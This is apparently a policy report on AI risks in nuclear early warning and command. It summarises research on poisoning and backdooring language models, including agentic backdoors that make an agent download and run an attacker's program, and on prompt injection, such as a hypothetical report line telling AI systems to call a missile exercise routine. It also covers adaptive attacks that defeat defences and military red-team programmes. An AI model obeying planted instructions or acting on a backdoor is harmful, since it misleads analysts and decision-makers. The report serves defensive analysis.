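Besides altering what a model sees, an adversary can tamper with the data it learns from or hide instructions in the text a finished model reads. McDonnell and colleagues connected corrupt training data to all three harms they feared. It could give a leader a false reason to escalate, make a weapon's software fail on a nuclear mission, or lead the software that guards weapons to admit the wrong people.

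They offered no experiments to support these claims. Other researchers have since tested parts of the idea, mostly on language models and mostly with much simpler goals than distorting a leader's view of a crisis.

### What 250 documents can do

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that a model learns something its builders did not intend. Researchers have paid most attention to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. If a few hundred documents always follow the trigger with the same kind of text, the model learns to expect that kind of text after the trigger. The rest of the training data probably does little to weaken this association, because it rarely contains the trigger.

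Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1 per cent is an enormous amount of text, so bigger models seemed safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), by a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

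Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Bigger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for each parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise write normally.

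To measure success, they scored how unpredictable each model's output was with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 points meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, but they worked about equally well in both.

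The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. A defence ministry is more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an adversary might infiltrate them, though the researchers note that nobody has closely studied how practical this would be.

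Gibberish was a convenient goal because the researchers could measure it without further training, but officers at a warning centre would notice it at once. An adversary would more likely want a model to do something subtler, such as play down one country's troop movements. Souly and colleagues left open whether subtler behaviour needs more poisoned documents. There is some evidence that poisoning can change a model's opinions. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences, cites an attack that poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data and raised the share of negative responses from zero to 40 per cent.

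Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. In one experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors can persist through safety training, but they had not planted theirs during pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the whole training sequence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then put each model through three further stages of clean training, which turned it into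 an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

This time, the hidden behaviour was an action. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which would occur naturally on that company's computers.

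| Parameters | Success with a naturally occurring trigger | Success with a planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of test requests for which the agent took the malicious action at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker would need only one success. The measure may make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 tries could result from an average success rate of only about 8 per cent per try. An adversary who needed a false assessment on one particular night would care about the success rate of a single try.

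The experiment also used far more poisoned text than the earlier one, since 0.1 per cent comes to about 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned text to about 500,000 tokens, the lowest amount they tried, the largest model still sometimes took the malicious action. An amount of text close to those 250 documents can therefore plant a hidden action in a model of this size, but the model may not take that action reliably.

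Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, in the style of a technical note or a record of a software change, generally worked better than imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. The prose documents are also harder to filter out because they have no distinctive format.

Success increased with model size, and Hu and colleagues worry that the trend may continue. This is an extrapolation, because their largest model was much smaller than today's leading commercial models. They also kept all the later training clean. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who can also poison several of the later stages, each of which uses its own data.

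### Looking for a backdoor

Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed these backdoors. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests if their training data had been poisoned and 58.3 per cent if it had not. On requests without the trigger, the finished agents took the malicious action in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. Suppose it occurs in one input in a million. A test with 10,000 realistic inputs would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. If the trigger were a phrase that officials use only in a nuclear crisis, a peacetime test might never include it.

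*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a review for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, describes two ways to search for poisoning. Before training, engineers can look for examples that differ greatly from the rest or have labels that conflict with those of similar examples. This catches crude attacks, but an attacker can make poisoned examples look statistically normal. After training, engineers can search for a small change to the input that always forces the same answer, which may be a trigger. They can also look for parts of the network that stay inactive on clean data. These searches may take a lot of computing, and some work only if the trigger is small and fixed.

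Hershkovitz concludes that many leading detectors do only slightly better than chance when less than 1 per cent of the data is poisoned. The conclusion draws on research on many kinds of model, so it may not apply equally to all of them. It is still discouraging, because no more than 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned in the two experiments on language models.

Strict filtering would have another drawback in nuclear warning, because filters that remove unusual examples also remove rare but genuine ones, and the most important events for a warning system are rare. The sunlight on high clouds that misled the Soviet satellites in 1983 would have looked like an anomaly in any training set, so a filter might have removed the example that could have taught a model to ignore it.

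### Where the training data would come from

Developers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train a system on. McDonnell and colleagues add that crises and wars usually differ from one another, so even good records of one may be a poor guide to the next. They imagine a decision aid that has learned in peacetime that a massive cyberattack could justify a nuclear response. In the middle of a major war with thousands of casualties, an enemy that launched a cyberattack instead of a missile strike might be trying to de-escalate. The aid could fail to account for this and recommend a nuclear response.

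That mistake can happen without an adversary, but the shortage of real data also makes poisoning easier and harder to notice. Developers have to use simulations, peacetime records or data from contractors, any of which an adversary could tamper with, and they have few real cases to check the result against. Engineers who suspect that someone has poisoned a car detector can photograph more cars to test it, but for a model that recognises missile attacks they can only run more simulations, perhaps from the same source as the training data.

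Much warning software works with measurements rather than text, so the experiments on language models are only indirect evidence about it. An experiment described in Hershkovitz's review is somewhat more relevant. In 2018 Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the training data of a simple numerical model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The recommended dose changed for 75 per cent of patients, by an average of 93 per cent. The researchers had calculated the poisoned records to cause the largest possible errors, which would be hard for an outsider who did not know a good deal about the model and its data.

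Language models can also be attacked through the companies and websites that supply them. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models. An adversary who had poisoned such a model could influence classified work without breaking into a classified network. If many agencies used the same model, they could all inherit the same backdoor and their systems could fail together. Hershkovitz is writing about defence in general and gives no evidence that nuclear command uses public models this way.

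In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders can get material into public training data. AI developers use copies of Wikipedia that the site produces on a predictable schedule, so a false edit made just before a copy would stay in the data even if volunteers soon corrected the live page. The researchers estimated that about 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia could be altered this way. They also found that an attacker could control 0.01 per cent of some image datasets for about $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still listed.

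Hershkovitz also describes Pravda, a Russian-linked network of more than 180 fraudulent news sites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to it in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The links show that the material is in places where developers may collect it, but they don't establish Hershkovitz's claim that the network "successfully poisons AI training data". A chatbot that repeats the network's claims might have learned them in training or found them in a web search. To show that poisoning had worked, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the material.

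Even if such propaganda never creates a backdoor, it can mislead both an analyst and a model, because they draw on the same public sources. Their agreement would then be weak evidence, just as two alarms triggered by the same cause are.

### Instructions hidden in an analyst's sources

Prompt injection requires no access to the model's training. A language model receives the user's request and the documents it must process as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. An attacker who can add a sentence to one of those documents may therefore be able to give the model instructions.

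Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise fifty foreign reports about a missile exercise, and one report contains a line telling AI systems to describe the exercise as routine and omit fuelling. If the model follows the instruction, the analyst gets a fluent summary and may never open that report. Shanahan's worry about summaries entering nuclear assessments without a note of their source applies here too. By the time a senior officer reads that the exercise is routine, nobody may remember that the judgement came from a language model.

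Vetting the documents a model reads would help less than vetting its training data. Intelligence analysts have to read what adversaries write, including official statements, military newspapers and intercepted messages, so an adversary can often get text to the model by publishing it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 proposed defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues argue that those tests were too easy, because they used fixed lists of known attacks or general methods not adapted to the defence. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

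Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted document. Reminding a model of its task does not help much if the planted text claims to be part of that task. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search for better wording raised the success rate above 95 per cent for both. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

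In 2025, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that the group's attacks beat each defence more than half the time.

These success rates do not predict how often an attack on a military system would work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and in some tests full access to the model, to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. The results also mix jailbreaks with prompt injection and come from different test sets. Still, the results show that, as with image classifiers, stopping known attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

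Newer research has begun to distinguish attackers who can practise on the target from those who cannot. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents that browse the web. One kind of attacker can try pages on the defended agent for up to ten rounds and learn from its responses. Another must reuse pages developed against a different agent. A foreign intelligence service attacking a classified system would usually be in the second position.

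*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences most likely to last use information that an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from or whether different models disagree about it. A military network could record the origin of every document and bar models from following instructions in foreign material, though it is difficult to make models ignore such instructions. Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often make the same mistakes, which makes disagreement between models less dependable than it sounds.

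### From one agent to the next

A planted instruction can travel further when several AI agents work together. Suppose one agent takes notes on foreign reports, a second compares the notes with other intelligence, and a third drafts the assessment. If the first agent copies an instruction planted in a report into its notes, the second receives it from another agent instead of a foreign source. A defence that marks trusted text might then mark the instruction as trusted. Filters on incoming documents would not catch it at that point either, because it is already inside the system.

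How far an instruction spreads depends on how agents are connected as well as how easily each one is fooled. In a hypothetical example, every agent that accepts an instruction repeats it to three others, each of which accepts it 30 per cent of the time. Each affected agent then affects an average of 0.9 others, and the instruction dies out after reaching about ten agents. If each agent writes to four others, the average rises to 1.2 and the instruction tends to keep spreading until there are no new agents to reach. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this change, because each is as easy to fool as before. The same threshold of 1 separated stable from unstable pairs of forces in the feedback between rivals.

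This calculation treats each agent's decision as independent, but agents built on the same model would tend to accept or reject the same instruction. Outcomes would therefore be more extreme than the calculation implies, since an instruction that fooled one agent would probably fool most of them, and one that failed on the first would usually fail on the rest.

Poisoning and planted text can also work together. Hu and colleagues tested the rare trigger by placing it inside an extract from something like a chat message, a support ticket or a log file, which another agent could easily pass on without knowing that it contained anything unusual. Their measure of success can be read as the chance that at least one of 32 copies of a model would take the malicious action after reading the same extract. For the largest model, this was 10.5 per cent on average with the rare trigger and 92.7 per cent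 with the naturally occurring trigger, which nobody would need to plant.

Hu and colleagues tested single agents, so they did not measure whether an affected agent would influence others. Designers also cannot assume that agents will be unable to reach one another, because METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had coordinated.

### Closed networks and unknown targets

A classified network would have stopped the attack in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because the agent had to download a program from the internet. It would also deprive an attacker of feedback from repeated attempts, which was used to produce the strongest prompt injections.

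However, an attack that only changes an assessment needs no outside connection, because the false summary would travel through the organisation by the normal route. Closed networks also have to import software, models and intelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology cites two attacks that got past such barriers. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. In the SolarWinds hack of 2020, attackers exploited a software supplier to reach its customers. The institute advises assuming, even for nuclear command, that an intruder has already got in.

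Lack of knowledge about the target system hinders prompt injection more than poisoning. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know the model's design, its other training data, or how it would later be trained or used. The attacker had to choose only a trigger and an action, and the same poisoned text worked on models of three sizes. But Hu and colleagues also assumed that the text would get into the training data, and a developer's filters might keep it out.

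A state that planted a backdoor would still not know whether the backdoor had survived later training, whether the rival had bought the affected model, or whether the model's output ever reached decision-makers. Testing the trigger might expose the backdoor. A government would be reckless to start a nuclear war on the assumption that the backdoor would work. It might plant one anyway, since the attempt takes few resources, and a backdoor intended for ordinary espionage could activate during a nuclear crisis without anyone having planned it.

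Keeping a record of where data came from makes tampering harder. Engineers can attach a cryptographic signature to data when a sensor collects it, so that any later change is detectable. The signature does not prove that the data was accurate when it was collected. This method works much better for a government's own radar recordings than for a commercial language model, whose buyer may have no list of the documents used to train it.

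### The liar's dividend

Suspicion alone can give an adversary the "liar's dividend" that the Institute for Security and Technology described, because leaders who doubt some of their data have reason to doubt the rest.

Even a small suspicion of tampering can greatly reduce the value of a warning, even if the system is working perfectly. In an invented example, a system raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time when a rival is preparing an attack and 1 per cent of the time when it is not. If a leader had put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, an alarm would raise it to about 48 per cent. If the leader also thought there was a 1 per cent chance that someone had corrupted the system so that it always gave an alarm, the same alarm would raise the chance of an attack to only about 31 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of corruption, it would raise it to only about 8 per cent.

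A leader who discounts a warning because of suspected data corruption may prevent a disaster if the suspicion is correct, but has discounted a real warning if it is false. A state planning a surprise attack could therefore gain by hinting beforehand that it had corrupted its rival's data. The plan might backfire, because a leader who no longer trusts the warning system may feel more pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them.

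Players in the institute's tabletop exercise kept asking how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data. They worried most when they depended on a single system that merged several data streams. Some feared that leaders would distrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. The exercise included AI researchers, who may have raised the problem more often than a group of officials would have.

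Some players suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, but others asked whether this was technically possible. If the system looks things up in a store of documents, its operators can restore an older copy. If a model has already learned from the bad data, Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy. Retraining could take far longer than a crisis, and for a commercial model, the government might not have the original data or know when the poisoned data was added. Officers would have to decide what to do with the suspect system in the meantime. Some players were willing to leave such systems running during a crisis to measure their accuracy, but not to rely on the results.

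## Tests of military systems

Armed forces try to find out how accurate a suspect system is before a crisis rather than during one. The Pentagon has tested AI on targets and planning problems, and its testers have broken into many of its weapon systems. There is much less public information on whether an adversary could fool a military AI system in the conditions where soldiers would use it.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

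In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile, and it performed well in perfect conditions. After a subtle change, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but Simpson said it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" (quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, 2021). He blamed the training data. Armed forces often have plenty of one kind of data, such as overhead imagery, and very little of any other.

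Misplaced confidence does more damage when another program uses it as input. Suppose a fusion program starts from even odds that a launcher is present and receives two independent reports, each rated 90 per cent certain. It would calculate odds of 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, in favour. If each report should have been rated only 25 per cent certain, the correct odds would be 9 to 1 against.

The trial is nearly five years old and covered one experimental program, so its percentages are weak evidence about current software. It did not involve an adversary. It is relevant to nuclear warning because a real attack would also produce unfamiliar data.

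Project Maven, the Pentagon's computer-vision programme, is in regular use, but its results are not much better. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

Those figures predate the 2026 war with Iran, and an average error rate cannot show whether AI or outdated data contributed to a particular strike, such as the one on a school in Minab. Investigators would have to find out when somebody last checked what the building was, whether a model had selected or ranked it as a target, and what the person who approved the strike could see.

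Maven has since gained a language model interface. At the African Lion exercise in Morocco in 2026, soldiers used Anthropic's Claude to query Maven's data in plain English, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). An American officer said that one decision took three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. The time saved does not show that the decision was better. A person still approved the target.

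In a 2025 Air Force test, AI planning tools produced more plans than before, and faster, but some of the plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example that the software might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. Catching a subtle error like this takes more expertise than catching an absurd one (Breaking Defense, 2025). The official who described the test expected later versions to make fewer such errors, but thought people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

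### Weapons that testers could take over

An adversary that can break into the computer running an AI system may not need to exploit any weakness in the AI itself. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes tests from 2012 to 2017 in which testers playing the adversary took control of major weapon systems under development relatively easily and went largely undetected. According to Newser, the problems included easily guessed passwords and known but unrepaired flaws.

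According to IEEE-USA InSight, officials in charge of the weapons had believed they were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. At least one system kept out remote intruders, though not insiders. But the tests were limited, and Lygaas quotes GAO as saying that the flaws the Pentagon knew about "likely represent a fraction of total vulnerabilities". The Pentagon has updated its policies and increased testing, so the findings may overstate the flaws in newer weapons. Older weapons, however, can stay in service for decades, and GAO thought the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of systems whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity.

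These were tests of weapons in general, not of AI or nuclear command. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* describes an audit of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American nuclear weapons. The agency was putting more digital systems into the weapons and the factories that make them. It was still trying to list which of those systems might have vulnerabilities, so it could not yet have tested them all thoroughly.

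Hartnett and colleagues doubted that an intruder inside a military network would bother to deceive its AI. But in nuclear warning, an intruder might prefer deception to destruction, because a warning centre that suddenly stopped working might look like the start of an attack.

### What GARD built and found

By 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, had set up a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD was meant to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and more realistic ways to test those defences.

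Its most lasting products were tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists four:

- Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed adversarial patches.
- A set of deliberately broken defences from Google Research, on which people can practise finding faults.

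DARPA (2021) reported that researchers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that it failed after even minor changes. The broken defences were included because this mistake was so common.

GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 financial year, after a final budget request of $10 million. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. This is DARPA's assessment of its own programme, and state-of-the-art defences can still be inadequate.

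Later researchers have found GARD's test material too narrow. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) argues that datasets such as APRICOT are insufficient for evaluating defences because they cover too few kinds of attack and do not sort patches by the detector they target. The paper's replacement dataset has 94 types of patch and 94,000 images.

### What a field trial changed

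The RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Pentagon, gives the best public example of how much the setting matters. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from American aerial photography, radar imaging and signals interception.

The researchers first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about the target model. Without an attack, a small image classifier was right 73 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about it and to 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data, so keeping the model secret helped only a little. The test used small everyday images, and the researchers recommended that the Pentagon repeat it on the models it actually uses.

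Their field trial was apparently the desert drone test in which Hartnett and colleagues found that printed patches failed. Zhang and colleagues add that at about 100 feet, but not higher, the patches still confused the detectors, which registered the Jeep as two objects. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

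They also calculated that if a patch worked in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The calculation holds for video at 30 frames a second if the patch's failures are spread evenly. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer. A satellite that takes only one picture as it passes would have no later frames in which to detect the vehicle.

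In radar images, they simulated metal corner reflectors on vehicles. The detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent, then recovered to 56 per cent after they retrained it on images with reflectors. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

That conclusion is reasonable for a long conventional campaign, but there are two reasons to be cautious about applying it to nuclear warning. The study left out decoys and other attempts to make AI report something false, which is how an adversary would fake an attack. The defence it describes also depends on having time to recover. The researchers expected software patches and new tactics to take days to weeks after someone noticed the problem, but a leader has minutes to respond to a missile warning.

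### SABER and the missing battlefield tests

DARPA created GARD's successor because researchers had usually tested attacks under what DARPA's *SABER* calls "relatively pristine control compared to what might be expected on a battlefield". The agency considered the security risks of AI on the battlefield largely unknown, so the attacks could be more or less dangerous there than in a laboratory.

The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), set out its design in March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team (people who play the adversary) tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail in reconnaissance and strike missions. The red team can combine physical objects, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare.

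Bastian told SIGNAL Media that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). His slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere with a system, and patches and backdoor triggers account for only one. An attacker could also manipulate the surroundings to corrupt future training data, tamper with a sensor or its data link, break into a database, alter the model, or probe it for information.

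SABER scores the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *w* add up to one. A lower *P* means more damage, so *R* rises as attacks become more harmful, faster or cheaper. The fourth and last experiment in each exercise is meant to beat the first by 40 per cent.

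Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 10 to 6 kilometres an hour, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. The red team could reach the 40 per cent goal, 2.8, by roughly halving the time and cost without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be useful progress for a testing team, but a rival state preparing to deceive a nuclear warning system might have years and a large budget, so *P* matters far more than the combined score for that threat.

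The systems SABER covers also limit what it can reveal about nuclear command. It covers discriminative AI, which sorts or labels its input, such as the software that recognises objects for a drone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that SABER does not cover language models. These are the tools most likely to reach nuclear assessments through ordinary intelligence work.

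No SABER results appear to be public yet, which is unsurprising because the contracts are recent. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

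### Why testing the parts does not certify the whole

Even good SABER results would cover only one vehicle or drone at a time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that testers concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and their surroundings interact. It calls for testing the whole system as well as the model. Testing nuclear command in this way presents three difficulties.

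The number of possible combinations makes interactions between systems hard to test. Saltini and colleagues cite an estimate that American NC3 has more than 200 systems, and 200 systems form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Testing one pair a day would take 54 years. Testers could skip most combinations because most of the systems probably never exchange data. But they would need to know which systems can affect each other, and some can do so without a data connection, as the bomber near Thule showed.

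Updates make a completed test out of date. If 20 connected programs each change twice a year, the combined system changes about every nine days, or about 30 times during one of SABER's exercises. A government could stop updating the software, but it would then have to leave flaws it had discovered unfixed. In RAND's study, quick retraining made corner reflectors a poor tactic, but such retraining would be a reason to test the whole system again.

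The third difficulty is that nobody can rehearse a real nuclear attack, so testers have to simulate one. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because the office could not stage scenarios with so many threats in the open air. But nobody can check a simulated nuclear attack against a real one, as engineers can check much of a fighter simulator against real flights.

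Missile defence has some of the same problems, since its radars and software also have to recognise ballistic missiles within minutes. In the 2025 financial year, the Missile Defense Agency showed that a new long-range radar could track a ballistic missile threat and pass the data to the command network. DOT&E's concerns still included cyberattack, the ability of systems to work together, and the need for accredited simulations with well-understood limits. DOT&E had too little data to make even a preliminary judgement of whether a group of connected systems used in American cyber operations was effective as a whole or could keep working under attack.

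Testers may also lack the resources to do more. The test office (DOT&E) reported in January 2025 that testers lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise for AI and cyber threats (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* again asked for substantial investment, and for larger and better connected test ranges that could assess many systems together under conditions including nuclear effects. GAO found in June 2026 that the office had a depleted workforce and 173 weapon programmes to oversee, according to Legis1.

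Even with more staff, it would be unclear how much testing is enough. The National Academies, in a study of Air Force AI, expect users to compare a new system's performance with performance before AI. A warning centre could do this for false alarms, because it has decades of records of them, but it has no such baseline for detecting a large attack.

### What secrecy leaves unknown

Outsiders do not know whether red teams have tested any AI used in or near nuclear warning, what those teams could do, or whether anyone fixed the flaws they found. Nor do they know how often such software is wrong or whether officers see its confidence scores. DARPA has said that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, but this reflects what the agency could say in public. There could have been a classified demonstration, or an attack that its victim never noticed.

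Secrecy also affects which questions researchers study. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined intercepted voice communications instead of electronic signals such as radar emissions, partly to keep their report unclassified. SABER's slides separate classified work from the rest of the programme, so its most serious findings may never become public.

Officials have reasons to release both good and bad test results. A frightening result can help win money for testing, while a successful defence makes a programme look worthwhile. Failures that an enemy could exploit are the most likely to stay secret, so the published cases are not a representative sample of either failures or successes.

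All these tests and audits are American, so they reveal little about how a rival's software performs.

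## Expert assessments and proposed safeguards

Public tests reveal little about nuclear command, so governments and foundations have funded expert workshops on it. The experts largely agree that AI can help in supporting roles and that no machine should decide to launch nuclear weapons. Many also think that keeping a person in charge of the launch decision will not correct errors made earlier. How much weight this agreement deserves depends partly on where the experts got their information.

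### How the experts reached their conclusions

McDonnell and colleagues drew on two workshops about imagined forces in 2035 to assess both the benefits and the risks of AI. They concluded that AI could lower nuclear risk in four areas: the safety and security of weapons, the ability of forces to survive an attack, the time leaders have to decide, and crisis de-escalation. In five other areas, including planning and missile defence, they thought AI could raise or lower the risk. Better missile defence, for instance, might reduce one state's fear of a small attack but lead its rival to doubt that its own forces could still retaliate.

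*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) covers the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Leadership Network commissioned literature surveys on the first four, and Saltini researched the American sources separately. At a workshop, experts from all five countries played two tabletop exercises about a crisis in which one side believed that the other was using AI in its nuclear command or elsewhere.

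The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a one-day, unclassified workshop in Washington with 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. The Institute for Security and Technology has used interviews and workshops as well as its tabletop game.

Participants in the Washington workshop saw little risk in using AI for logistics and predictive maintenance, but much more in using it for planning, targeting and advising leaders. Saltini found that all five powers reject complete automation of nuclear decisions but see value in AI for early warning, intelligence, communications and decision support. All five therefore see value in at least one of the uses that most worried the workshop participants.

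That group also counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, which is surprising given the history of false alarms. The participants seem to have been thinking of the rule-based software that already merges warning data. They concluded that AI is safest where there are clear measures of success, real data and time for people to check the output. A machine-learning model for recognising a large nuclear attack would have none of these.

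### What the agreement is worth

These assessments are less independent than they look. The same State Department bureau paid for the CNA and European studies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, funded the Washington workshop. The workshop's background paper drew on work by the Institute for Security and Technology. Alice Saltini, who wrote the European study, also co-wrote that institute's 2025 account of NC3 and a proposal for a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch. Experts who read the same reports and know about the same few false alarms will tend to reach the same conclusions, even if those conclusions are wrong.

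*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a survey of 85 experts, most of whom thought that emerging technologies such as AI made inadvertent nuclear escalation more likely. The survey is good evidence of opinion in the field, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger is, because experts on accidental nuclear war get almost no feedback on whether their judgments are right. Most also lack classified data. Those who have it cannot discuss it at an unclassified meeting, so a problem may exist even if they do not mention it.

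Participants with government experience told the Washington workshop that much American equipment was too old to run modern AI, which gave officials time to set rules before adopting it. That time may be running out. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander was referring to the analysis of large data streams, which could include work well outside the warning chain.

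Experts disagree about how leaders will treat AI. Some people in Washington expected older national leaders to distrust it, while others thought leaders accepted it more readily than their staff did. In the European exercises, many players fell back on traditional systems for both data analysis and early warning during the crisis. Younger players seemed readier to trust AI, and players were more likely to accept its advice when it matched what they already believed. These observations come from two exercises, but the last is worrying because an AI system that gave good and bad advice equally often could still push a leader towards escalation if the leader acted only on the aggressive advice.

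### The case for AI in nuclear command

Supporters of AI point out that people also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or have too much data to read. People outside the companies that sell the software are also interested in its benefits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable where one of the two themes was how AI tools might reduce nuclear risk.

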